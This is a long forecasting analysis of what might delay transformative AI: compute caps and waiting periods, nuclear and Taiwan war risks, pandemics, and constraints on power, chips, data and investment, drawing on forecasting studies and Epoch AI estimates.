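Anthropic's 14-day wait binds only Anthropic, so it can delay TED-AI by at most the company's lead over its rivals. Lifland's figures are therefore better read as the effect of a rule that every leading company follows.

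*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, AI Futures Project, 2026) argues that an American rule would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country that starts six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up rather than six, because it has less left to copy as the gap closes.

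That calculation assumes the follower breaks the agreement at the start of the pause. If both countries stop for two years while their compute keeps growing, and the follower then breaks the agreement, it catches up in 5.7 months. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months, even if it broke the agreement at the start.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage over China in AI compute at nine to one and argues that the United States therefore has room to slow down. Under Gan's square-root relationship between compute and research speed, China would do research at one-third of the American speed, not counting any gains from copying. An American pause could then delay TED-AI by more than a year even if China kept going, but only if the United States stayed paused while China overtook it.

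Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and American companies did not. If four American companies split the American total equally, each would have only 2.25 times as much compute as a single Chinese project. Smuggled chips would narrow the gap further.

### Ways around the rules

SB 27, a bill introduced in California in December 2026, combines a compute cap with a waiting period from April 2027, but leaves the size of the cap and the length of the wait blank. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, think it could gain a year or so if things go well. They also list several ways around it:

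- The bill exempts models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, and a new model below that limit may already be better than the larger but older ones that a wait of several months would allow.
- Startups could do AI research with the newest models without waiting, and the results could find their way back to the leading companies.
- Each developer could choose how to count its own computing operations, which would let it report a smaller research share.
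- Independent checks on the reported shares would not start until October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

Better audits would close some of these gaps. In the full version of the compute proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) estimate that additional measures could limit the error in a company's reported figures to about 6%, even if the company was trying to cheat. If a company could then hide research that used 6% of its total compute, a reported research share of 15% would really be 21%. By Gan's formula, the delay would fall from about nine months to seven.

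### Whether a pause would end the boom

All these estimates assume that compute keeps growing during the slowdown. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, a post arguing against a pause, wolajacy (2026) expects that it would not. In wolajacy's view, rapid progress in AI attracts more investment, which in turn sustains the progress. A pause "probably equals an AI winter" because it would break this cycle, leaving only the slow improvement of chips to carry AI forward. As evidence that investors are easily frightened, wolajacy cites the market reaction to the recent crisis over Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

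In Gan's model, a one-year pause at the Automated Coder would delay TED-AI by 5.2 months if compute kept growing. The delay would be about 20 months if the pause also stopped the growth of compute, which then doubled every two years instead of every six months. It would be longer still if companies also shut down data centres or investors stayed away for years.

The argument is much weaker for a compute cap, because companies could sell the compute they no longer used for research. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of compute that serves customers more than doubles. Gan cites a 2026 filing in which Anthropic states that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply. Anthropic also warns in the filing that its infrastructure might be poorly suited to its needs if they changed, which could happen if it built data centres for training and then had to stop training.

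## War, pandemic and other catastrophes

A war could destroy chip factories and data centres, which a deliberate slowdown would leave standing. To estimate how much catastrophes might hold back transformative AI, a forecaster needs the chance that a catastrophe comes first and the chance that it then causes a delay.

Forecasters have put much more work into estimating how likely a catastrophe is than how it would affect AI. Several large studies estimate the probability of nuclear war, but the best evidence about how a war would affect AI comes from economists who were estimating its effect on trade and output.

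### Estimating a risk with almost no record

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Laplace's rule of succession turns a record like this into a probability. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule puts the chance that it happens in the next trial at:

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

If each of the 81 years from August 1945 to August 2026 counts as a trial, the chance of a nuclear attack in the following year is (0 + 1) / (81 + 2), or 1.2%. Each further year without an attack lowers the rate slightly, and the chance of getting through the next *m* years without one is 82 / (82 + *m*). The chance of at least one attack is therefore 2.4% over two years and 23% over 24 years.

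The rule assumes no prior knowledge, so in August 1945 it would have given a 50% chance of another nuclear attack within a year. It also ignores how large an attack would be. It gives 1.2% both for an attack that kills a thousand people and for one that kills a billion, because neither has happened since 1945. The record rules out little. Even if the true rate were 3.7% a year, there would be about a 5% chance of 81 years without a nuclear attack.

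Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, disagreed about which events to count when estimating the base rate of a nuclear catastrophe. Most often they put it at zero, because the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed too few people to meet the tournament's definition. Others counted every hostile use of nuclear weapons, which gave one or two in 77 years. Some excluded even the two bombings because they were products of a world war. One team found that such choices could change the answer tenfold or more.

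Near misses also provide some evidence. The Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war in 1962, and in 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly dismissed a computer warning of an American missile attack. A forecaster can list such incidents and estimate how likely each was to end in a nuclear attack. Ten incidents with a 2% chance each, spread over 81 years, imply a rate of about 0.25% a year. Twenty incidents with a 10% chance each imply about 2.5% a year. Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth, because governments may have kept some incidents secret, and an incident that ended safely could also show that the safeguards work.

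Another method is to estimate the chance of each step in a chain, such as a crisis, fighting between nuclear powers, a first nuclear strike and attacks on cities, and then multiply those chances. This also multiplies disagreements, so if one forecaster's estimates are ten times another's at each of four steps, their final answers differ by a factor of 10,000. In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. According to the Carnegie Endowment, their answers ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion.

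### What the nuclear forecasts say

Structured elicitation means asking many informed people the same precise question, having them explain their answers, and combining the results. The 2022 tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various risks. Over four stages from June to October, they made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and tried to persuade each other. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so for distant dates the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say.

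The institute returned to nuclear risk in a larger study, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters. The experts needed at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. Participants typically spent nine hours on two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words. The main question was whether nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045.

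| Event | Superforecasters | Nuclear experts |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people by 2030 (2022 tournament) | 4% | 4.5% |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity by 2030 (2022) | 0.5% | 1% |
| The same by 2050 (2022) | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| The same by 2100 (2022) | 4% | 8% |
| Nuclear weapons leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 (2022) | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people by 2045 (2024 study) | 1% | 5% |

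All these figures are medians. The tournament had at most 13 nuclear experts on any of these questions, and only four on the first, so the 2024 study is a much better guide to expert opinion. Its figures work out to about 0.25% a year for the experts and 0.05% for the superforecasters. Both are well below the 1.2% from Laplace's rule, partly because the rule, applied to the record since 1945, covers nuclear attacks of any size.

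The superforecasters' answers are hard to reconcile. A war that kills 10 million people must be more likely than one that kills a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million. Yet the 2024 group gave the smaller war a 1% chance by 2045, while the 2022 group gave the larger one a 1.8% chance by 2050. The extra five years explain only a little of the difference. The groups had at most some members in common, and the 2022 tournament took place in the first year of the war in Ukraine, which may also have contributed. Even so, the mismatch suggests that an answer of 1% could easily have been 2% or 3%.

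The disagreement between experts and superforecasters is also hard to settle. People who worry about nuclear war may be more likely to make a career of studying it, which would raise the experts' estimates. Superforecasters have good records, but Williams and colleagues note that most of the evidence for forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within six months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 short-range questions from the tournament. A careful forecaster would probably use the whole range from 0.05% to 0.25%.

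The 2024 study is still the main source for current estimates. A later article based on it, presented in the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, gives the same 5% and 1%. Participants made these forecasts before New START expired and the 2026 war in Iran began. The more worried participants often mentioned weaker arms control and fighting that involved nuclear powers, so they might well give higher figures today.

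In the same study, the median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. If the overall risk is 5% and an invasion raises it to 10%, the cases with an invasion contribute 2.5 percentage points, half of the total. The median expert thought violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk but gave it only a 5% chance of happening by 2030, so it contributes 0.75 points. These calculations are rough because they combine medians that may come from different people.

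### The chance of a war over Taiwan

An invasion of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, is much more likely than a nuclear catastrophe. The experts' 25% chance of an invasion by 2030 is about 5% a year. The online post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* quotes higher probabilities from the prediction market Manifold, about 22% for an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The post's author thought 22% was perhaps too high and had bet against it.

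Estimates for the near future have since fallen. *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (The Straits Times, October 2026) reported that American officials considered an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely. Xi had told his forces to be ready by 2027, but his anti-corruption campaign delayed their preparations by removing so many commanders. Beijing also wants to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election produces a friendlier government. The officials expect the danger to rise if the Democratic Progressive Party, which champions Taiwan's separate identity, wins a fourth consecutive term.

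Michael DeSombre, a senior American diplomat, likewise said investors were overestimating the chance of a conflict by 2027, according to Taipei Times' *Strait war risk exaggerated* (2026). A diplomat has reasons to calm investors, but the officials who told Reuters much the same spoke anonymously and gave specific military reasons. Bloomberg Economics (2026) also thinks war is probably not imminent, but expects the risk to keep rising as China's forces improve and its leaders lose patience.

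A constant yearly rate is therefore a poor fit for the risk of an invasion of Taiwan. Suppose the chance of an invasion is 1% in 2027 and 4% in each year after that. The cumulative chance is then 1% by the end of 2027 and 12% by the end of 2030. The risk is almost negligible for someone who expects TED-AI in 2027, but not for someone who expects it in 2031.

These figures also leave out a blockade, in which China could cut off Taiwan's trade, including its chip exports, to try to force it to submit. A blockade would cost China less than an invasion and carry less risk, so the chance of a serious interruption to the chip supply must be higher than the chance of an invasion.

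### The chance of a severe pandemic

Pandemics have a longer record than nuclear wars. The influenza of 1918 and Covid-19 each killed more than ten million people within a few years. Two such events in about 125 years is a rate of 1.6% a year. But Covid-19 had little visible effect on AI progress. OpenAI published GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in May 2020, during the first wave. Programmers could work from home, and the data centres kept running.

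A pandemic would probably have to be much worse to delay AI by years. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of a biological catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 at 1.8%, less than half their figure for nuclear weapons. Experts and superforecasters both considered a biological catastrophe less likely than a nuclear or AI one, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. The institute worried about spreading dangerous ideas, so it asked about engineered and natural germs in a separate survey, where participants did not debate their answers.

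AI could make engineered pandemics more likely. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

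*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar result for attackers working alone. In its model, AI that taught more science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack, could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. The paper equates this with 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, far fewer than Covid-19 caused. Most of these epidemics would barely slow AI down, so forecasters who used 1.5% or 1.0% as the yearly chance of a catastrophe that holds back AI would overstate that chance.

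### What a war over Taiwan would destroy

Taiwan makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips, the kind that do the calculations in phones and data centres. TSMC earns 70% of what chip designers worldwide pay outside manufacturers to make their chips. Bloomberg Economics describes several ways a war could stop this production. Many of Taiwan's military targets are close to its chip plants, so even accurate missiles might damage the plants. Cyberattacks could cut off their power and water, a blockade would keep out supplies, and engineers might not want to work under siege.

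Chip plants elsewhere would also produce less, because they depend on Taiwan for materials and for packaging, the step that turns finished silicon into usable chips. In the Bloomberg model, a war between the United States and China cuts production of advanced electronics outside China by 75%, and a blockade cuts it by 60%. The war costs the world economy $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of its output, in the first year. Output falls by 6.6% in the United States, 11% in China and 23% in South Korea.

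On its site Vision of Humanity, the Institute for Economics and Peace estimates nearly the same cost for a war, $10 trillion, and $2.7 trillion for a blockade. Tom's Hardware reports a Taiwanese researcher's claim that a single missile hitting the Hsinchu Science Park, where TSMC has six large plants, could reduce world output by 6–10%. That is about as much damage as Bloomberg expects from a whole war, so the figure is probably too high. Chip plants can recover quickly from smaller shocks. After a strong earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had most of its machines running again within a day.

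None of these estimates covers rebuilding. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites two that do. According to one report, other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. A more pessimistic discussion has world processor production falling to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. The shorter figure seems to be about matching TSMC's technology, which is easier than replacing its output. TSMC's first plant in Arizona took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production, in peacetime and with help from Taiwan. A full recovery of chip supply in three to six years therefore seems more plausible than either extreme.

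AI companies would still have the chips they already own. Li Gan's model, in which research speed rises with the square root of compute, gives a rough idea of how much a shortage would delay AI. If the shock comes at the start of the 18-month step from the Automated Coder to TED-AI, the results are:

| What happens to computing power | Months to TED-AI | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps doubling every six months | 18 | 0 |
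| Deliveries of new chips fall by 75% and stay there | 27 | 9 |
| Deliveries stop completely | 32 | 14 |
| Deliveries stop and half the existing chips are lost | 45 | 27 |

The delay depends heavily on timing. If deliveries stop 12 months into the 18-month step, TED-AI arrives only about five weeks late, because the companies already have most of the chips they need. If the step would instead have taken three years, and deliveries stop for the first three years before growth resumes, the delay is more than two and a half years. So forecasters who think AI still needs much more compute have much more reason to worry about Taiwan than those who think the present stock is nearly enough.

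A war could also destroy existing chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) points out that data centres, power supplies and undersea cables have become targets in recent wars, and cites Iran's attacks on Amazon data centres in 2026. A cyberattack on the electricity grid could shut down a data centre without touching it. Armed forces might take over computing capacity that companies had been using for research. Investors might lose confidence at the same time, and a fall in AI investment would slow construction of new data centres.

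The United States would not necessarily lose its lead. The Taiwan post argues that Chinese chip plants would be more likely to survive but aren't yet very competitive. The United States would stop selling chips to China and would still have TSMC's Arizona plant and Intel's factories. Both countries might slow down while the gap between them stayed much the same.

### After a nuclear exchange

A nuclear war's effect on AI would depend on where the bombs fell. Experts in the 2024 study spread the risk fairly evenly over five possible conflicts: Russia and NATO, China and the United States, the Korean Peninsula, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. The first three involve countries that design advanced chips, make them or build the machines that make them. If all five conflicts were equally likely, about 60% of nuclear catastrophes would directly hit the AI supply chain. The experts' 5%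 probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 would then imply a 3% probability of one that directly hits that supply chain.

No modern economy has ever had to recover from a nuclear exchange. Hiroshima regained its prewar population by the late 1950s, but it was one city in a country that could rebuild it, with help from abroad. After a large exchange, many industrial cities would need rebuilding at once, and few undamaged countries could help. Advanced chip-making is particularly exposed because nearly all of it is in the northern hemisphere, and the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips is in the Netherlands. South America and Australia have never had an advanced chip industry, so survivors there would have to build one.

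How much a nuclear war would hold back AI also depends heavily on nuclear winter, the cooling that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some tournament participants thought even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would. A severe nuclear winter could cause famine even in countries that were not bombed, where food would be a more urgent need than chips.

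A long delay is much more likely than a permanent stop, which would require human extinction or a collapse from which nobody ever recovered. The nuclear experts in the tournament gave an 8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100, but only a 0.55% chance that they would leave fewer than 5,000 survivors. These figures imply that about 93% of such catastrophes would leave at least 5,000 people alive, and the superforecasters' figures imply 98%. The forecasts don't cover how often the survivors would rebuild an industry capable of making advanced AI, or how long that would take. The delay could be 10 years after a limited war and 100 after a collapse, but there is very little evidence for choosing between these lengths.

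### Whether war would speed up AI

Governments at war sometimes develop technology quickly. The United States built an atomic bomb within three years of starting the Manhattan Project in 1942. A war over Taiwan could likewise lead governments to pay for new chip plants, waive planning rules and put scientists to work on military AI.

In the online discussion of the 2043 estimate, one commenter put the chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make transformative AI by 2043 more likely at maybe 20%. The commenter thought the chance would be higher if the war started by about 2030, because there would be time to build replacement factories and benefit from the extra spending. It would be close to zero if the war started in 2041, because the factories would be missing in the years just before 2043. In the essay, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders warned that even an invasion that didn't lead to a wider war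 would bring sanctions that shut down most of the world's AI chip production.

The Manhattan Project is a weaker precedent than it looks for war speeding up AI. America's factories were beyond the enemy's reach, and physicists in 1942 were short of money and official support, whereas AI companies already have enormous budgets. In a war over Taiwan they would lack chips, and governments can't buy chips that nobody is making. Wars elsewhere, such as those in Ukraine and Iran, left the main chip plants untouched, and AI progress did not slow.

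War could also lead governments to attack each other's AI projects. The Taiwan post describes a scenario in which leaders realise during the fighting how important advanced AI could be, and then start secret projects, bomb chip plants and data centres, or assassinate researchers. This would leave little room for safety work or any agreement on AI. It could speed up AI development on the winning side, but it could also delay AI for a long time if the two countries did each other enough damage. The chance of a delay after an invasion is therefore high but not 100%. The commenter's 20% does not imply an 80% chance of delay, because an invasion might also make little difference.

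### Whether AI makes these catastrophes more likely

The estimates so far treat war and disease as independent of AI, but AI might make both more likely. In May 2026 the Federation of American Scientists examined how this could happen, drawing on workshops with more than 300 people. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, funded the work.

AI could cause a nuclear crisis by leading countries to misread events. Military AI can give uncertain answers that are hard to check, so officers might mistake a fault in their own system for an enemy attack. The enemy might then take their response as a deliberate threat. AI also speeds up warnings and planning, which leaves leaders less time to doubt a false alarm the way Petrov did. It also links different kinds of warfare. An AI-guided strike on a radar station, for example, could look like an attempt to disable a country's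 nuclear forces if the station also served them.

The race to build AI could also cause a war. A government that expected a rival to gain a permanent lead might disrupt the rival's data centres first. Lawfare considers this possible for China. China's leaders may not believe that a breakthrough is close, but if they came to think the United States was near one, they could look for ways to slow American progress. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made a similar assumption when they raised their odds of war for scenarios in which AGI is close.

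The federation gives good reasons to expect higher risks as AI improves, but it gives no probabilities and no way to calculate how much the risks would rise. It acknowledges that there are few if any real cases of AI supporting nuclear decisions, and it thinks AI is unlikely to help terrorists build advanced nuclear weapons soon. AI might even reduce some of the danger, for instance by improving early warning or speeding up vaccine design.

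### How short dates shrink the risk

Even a small yearly risk builds up over time, as Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* points out, so the chance that a catastrophe comes first depends heavily on when a forecaster expects transformative AI. The table applies the rates discussed above from the start of 2027. Its dates roughly match the AI Futures Project's forecasts for TED-AI, Scott Alexander's median for AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median for AGI.

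| Catastrophe | By end of 2028 | By end of 2034 | By end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe at the superforecasters' rate (0.05% a year) | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Nuclear catastrophe at the experts' rate (0.25% a year) | 0.5% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Invasion of Taiwan (1% in 2027, then 4% a year) | 5% | 26% | 61% |

The 61% figure for Taiwan partly reflects the method used to calculate it, which assumes that today's tension will last another 25 years. A settlement or a change of leadership could end that tension sooner, and many forecasters would expect the yearly risk to fall if nothing had happened by the mid-2030s.

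The chance of a delay also depends on how likely each event is to cause one. Suppose an invasion of Taiwan has a 70% chance of delaying AI by at least a year, and a nuclear catastrophe 60%. At the experts' rate, the two together give about a 4% chance of such a delay for someone who expects AI at the end of 2028, and about 19% for someone who expects it at the end of 2034. Nearly all of this risk comes from an invasion of Taiwan. Adding the two risks counts some cases twice, since a war over Taiwan could turn nuclear. The total also overstates the risk for the earlier date, because a war that starts only months before TED-AI would probably delay it by less than a year.

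The Taiwan post accepts this reasoning and advises people who are confident that superintelligence will be close before 2030 to give the argument less weight. The main exception is a risk that AI creates, because it would be highest just before transformative AI arrives. If the experts' nuclear rate rose from 0.25% to 1% a year for the last two years before transformative AI, those two years would carry a 2% risk, as much as eight years at the ordinary rate.

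## Limits on electricity, chips, data and money

AI development could also slow without a war, law or treaty if companies ran short of electricity, chips, data or money. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, an August 2024 report from the research group Epoch AI, is the most detailed public analysis of whether they will. At the time, the training compute of leading models was growing about fourfold a year, a rate that nothing physical can sustain for long. A forecaster needs to know whether a shortage will come before transformative AI and how much it would slow progress.

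### The largest possible training run

The study estimates the largest training run that each of four inputs would allow in 2030, and the smallest of these estimates is the limit. It uses a benchmark of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the size that training runs would reach by then if they grew fourfold a year. That is about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, which took about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2.

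| Input | Largest run in 2030, in FLOP (80% range) | Yearly growth that the low end still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 2.8-fold |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 3.7-fold |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 3.4-fold |
| Delays in moving data during training | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 6.5-fold |

The last column is calculated from a starting point of 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024. Even at the low end of the range for electricity, the most limiting input, training runs could still grow almost threefold a year.

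The ranges come from a simulation. For each uncertain quantity, such as yearly growth in chip production, the researchers chose a low, a middle and a high value, and a computer drew many combinations. They linked some of the quantities, because investors who pay for more chips will probably pay for more electricity too. These links affect the results. For example, if power and chips each had an 80% chance of being sufficient, both would be sufficient 64% of the time if they were unrelated, but 80% of the time if they were always sufficient or insufficient together.

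Epoch AI concludes that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is "likely" to be feasible by 2030. The range for electricity suggests a little more doubt. On a logarithmic scale, 2 × 10^29 is exactly in the middle of that range, which implies roughly even odds that there will be enough power for the full trend.

### From gigawatts to FLOP

A short calculation turns a power supply into a training run:

FLOP = (power ÷ power per chip) × calculations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

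Llama 3.1 405B, a large model released in 2024, provides a check. Meta trained it on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 needs about 1,700 watts, including cooling, networking and other equipment, so the run needed about 27 megawatts. An H100 can do about 10^15 calculations a second at the precision Meta used. At 40% of that speed, the chips would do 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 72 days, which matches the published figure.

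A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times as large as Llama's but would need only about 200 times the power, or roughly 6 gigawatts (GW). Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030. Using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones would double the efficiency again, and training for three times as long would cut the power needed at any moment to a third. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24.

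In 2030, the largest company could have about 8 GW of power for one training run. American data centres had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024, and at 15% growth a year they would have about 90 GW in 2030. Ordinary computing would take 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. The 8 GW estimate assumes that the largest company has a third of this and uses 80% of its share for one training run.

That is enough, but not by much. The 30 GW is the difference between two larger numbers, so a small error in either changes it a lot. If total capacity grew by 12% a year instead of 15%, AI would get about 19 GW and the largest run about 5 GW, which is less than the run needs.

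Companies can't always fix a power shortage by spending more. They can build a gas or solar plant in under two years, but a new transmission line typically takes about ten, and new power plants in the United States had recently been waiting an average of five years to connect to the grid. The study therefore assumes that supply grows only as fast as utilities and independent analysts had forecast. A company willing to pay for its own power stations and plan three to five years ahead could get considerably more power.

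According to the study, a single site is unlikely to exceed 5 GW by 2030, so the largest runs would be spread over several sites. The time signals take to travel between sites would then limit the size of a run. A fibre-optic loop linking data centres across the United States might be 11,000 km long, and signals would take about 110 milliseconds to go around it twice, as they must for each update to the model. That allows about 240 million updates in 300 days. If the model processes 60 million tokens (words or pieces of words) between updates, the run could reach 6 × 10^31 FLOP, 300 times the trend. Delays between chips inside a data centre are a more serious limit, because each batch of data has to pass through the model's layers one after another, but that limit is also well above the trend.

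### Power and chips since 2024

Companies have built data centres faster than the study projected. In September 2026 the largest one in operation was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI put the power available to its computing equipment at 946 megawatts. Adding 20% for cooling and other overheads gives about 1.1 gigawatts for the whole site.

By the formula above, with 8-bit numbers and two years of improvement in chips, Colossus 2 could do a run of about 8 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. The fourfold trend implies only about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026. The larger run would take up the entire site, and companies also need chips for experiments and for serving customers. Still, electricity does not yet seem to limit the size of training runs.

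The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate, one site would reach 5 GW in mid-2028 and 9 GW in early 2029. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* quotes an April 2025 projection by Epoch AI that the leading system would need 9 GW in June 2030. Either the doubling will slow, or Epoch AI's earlier projection was too low.

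The record for computing power at one site has doubled even faster, every seven months by Epoch AI's count. The difference between the two rates implies that computing per watt has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, compared with the 1.28 assumed in the 2024 study.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, but Epoch AI estimates that it has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This rate is still in the upper half of the range implied by the 2024 study, which was 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year. The study assumed that manufacturers would make 30% to 100% more AI chips each year and that new chips would be 44% faster each year. Signs of further slowing are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

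The study also correctly predicted that manufacturers would be short of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips, rather than of the silicon that does the calculations. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that this happened in 2025.

A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take almost 20 million H100s or their equivalent. If one company could get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to total about 100 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* counted roughly 15 million delivered by late 2025. World capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold a year, and at that rate it would pass 100 million in late 2027.

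The leading developers can also increase their compute faster than the world total for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists an estimate that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their compute grew fourfold a year and the world total grew 2.5-fold, they would be using all of it after about three years, and could then grow only as fast as the total. To keep up the old pace, the whole industry would have to build faster, which Epoch AI thinks would require "dramatic economic changes" because AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

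### Whether training data will run out

A common rule for using compute efficiently is to train a model on about 20 tokens for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. Training takes about six calculations per parameter per token. If *D* is the number of tokens, then:

FLOP = 6 × (*D* / 20) × *D* = 0.3 × *D*²

The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text after duplicates are removed. By this formula, that is enough for a run of 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP, less than half the 2030 benchmark, which needs about 800 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that images and video could add the equivalent of another 400 trillion, which would bring the total to just enough for the benchmark. But that estimate depends on how many tokens of text an image is worth, for which the study's range is 2 to 290. Data has the widest range of the four inputs because squaring *D* magnifies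 the uncertainty. Squaring also means that doubling the data allows four times as much compute.

These estimates treat data as something that people produce and companies collect, but much training now uses data that models generate. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Developers also train models on synthetic data, meaning text that other models have written. In both cases, a company can make more data by using more compute.

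The 2024 study left synthetic data out of its ranges because the evidence was mixed, but it estimated that generating enough good data for a new model might take about as much compute as training it, doubling the total. If compute grows fourfold a year, that doubling would delay a developer by six months. At 2.5-fold growth, the delay would be nine months. Synthetic data could also require much more compute. To train AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute on simulated games as on the training itself. That ratio would mean a delay of more than three years at the faster growth rate and about five at the slower one.

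The method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and much of mathematics. Business plans and essays are harder to judge, and if the judge makes mistakes, generating more attempts eventually stops improving the data. Models trained too heavily on the output of other models can also get worse, a problem called model collapse.

Outsiders can't easily tell how close developers are to running out of data, because developers publish little about what they train on. The estimates of the total stock still date from 2024. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a later report, argues that data, compute, energy and investment can all keep growing until 2030. A more pessimistic forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, predicts that natural text will run out between about 2027 and 2029 and suggests that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already has. If that is right,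 synthetic data can't replace human text. Otherwise, a shortage of data mainly makes training more expensive.

### Money as an input

The supply of chips and electricity depends on investment. Ma (2026) reports in *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year* that a handful of large technology companies will invest about $800 billion in 2026, twice as much as in 2025, and an estimated $1 trillion or more in 2027. In the United States, investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, up from 0.7% before the AI boom.

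Nvidia's chief executive has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, the 6 GW needed for the 2030 benchmark would cost up to $300 billion, less than a third of the investment expected in 2027. The company training the model could also keep using the chips after the training run.

Sources disagree on whether money is already the tightest input. The Information's article on a panel of executives from three companies that rent out AI chips describes capital as the main bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for Anthropic. Both may be right, since a leading developer can attract partners and investors more easily than a smaller company that borrows to build. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on computing at almost $10 billion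 for the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

But the boom is becoming more dependent on outside money. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at five of the largest technology companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings, so higher interest rates or nervous investors could slow their spending.

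Several forecasters expect AI investment to slow. According to Ma, Vicky Redwood of the research firm Capital Economics calculates that yearly AI revenue from outside customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030 to justify the spending. She thinks this is possible but unlikely, and expects investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and then fall by about 10% in 2028. Wall Street banks also expect AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *华尔街大行预测2027年美国GDP增速降至1.9%至2.5%，AI投资越过峰值* (2026). JPMorgan's economists call this a benign slowdown, while Bank of America's warn that a collapse in AI spending would raise the risk of a recession.

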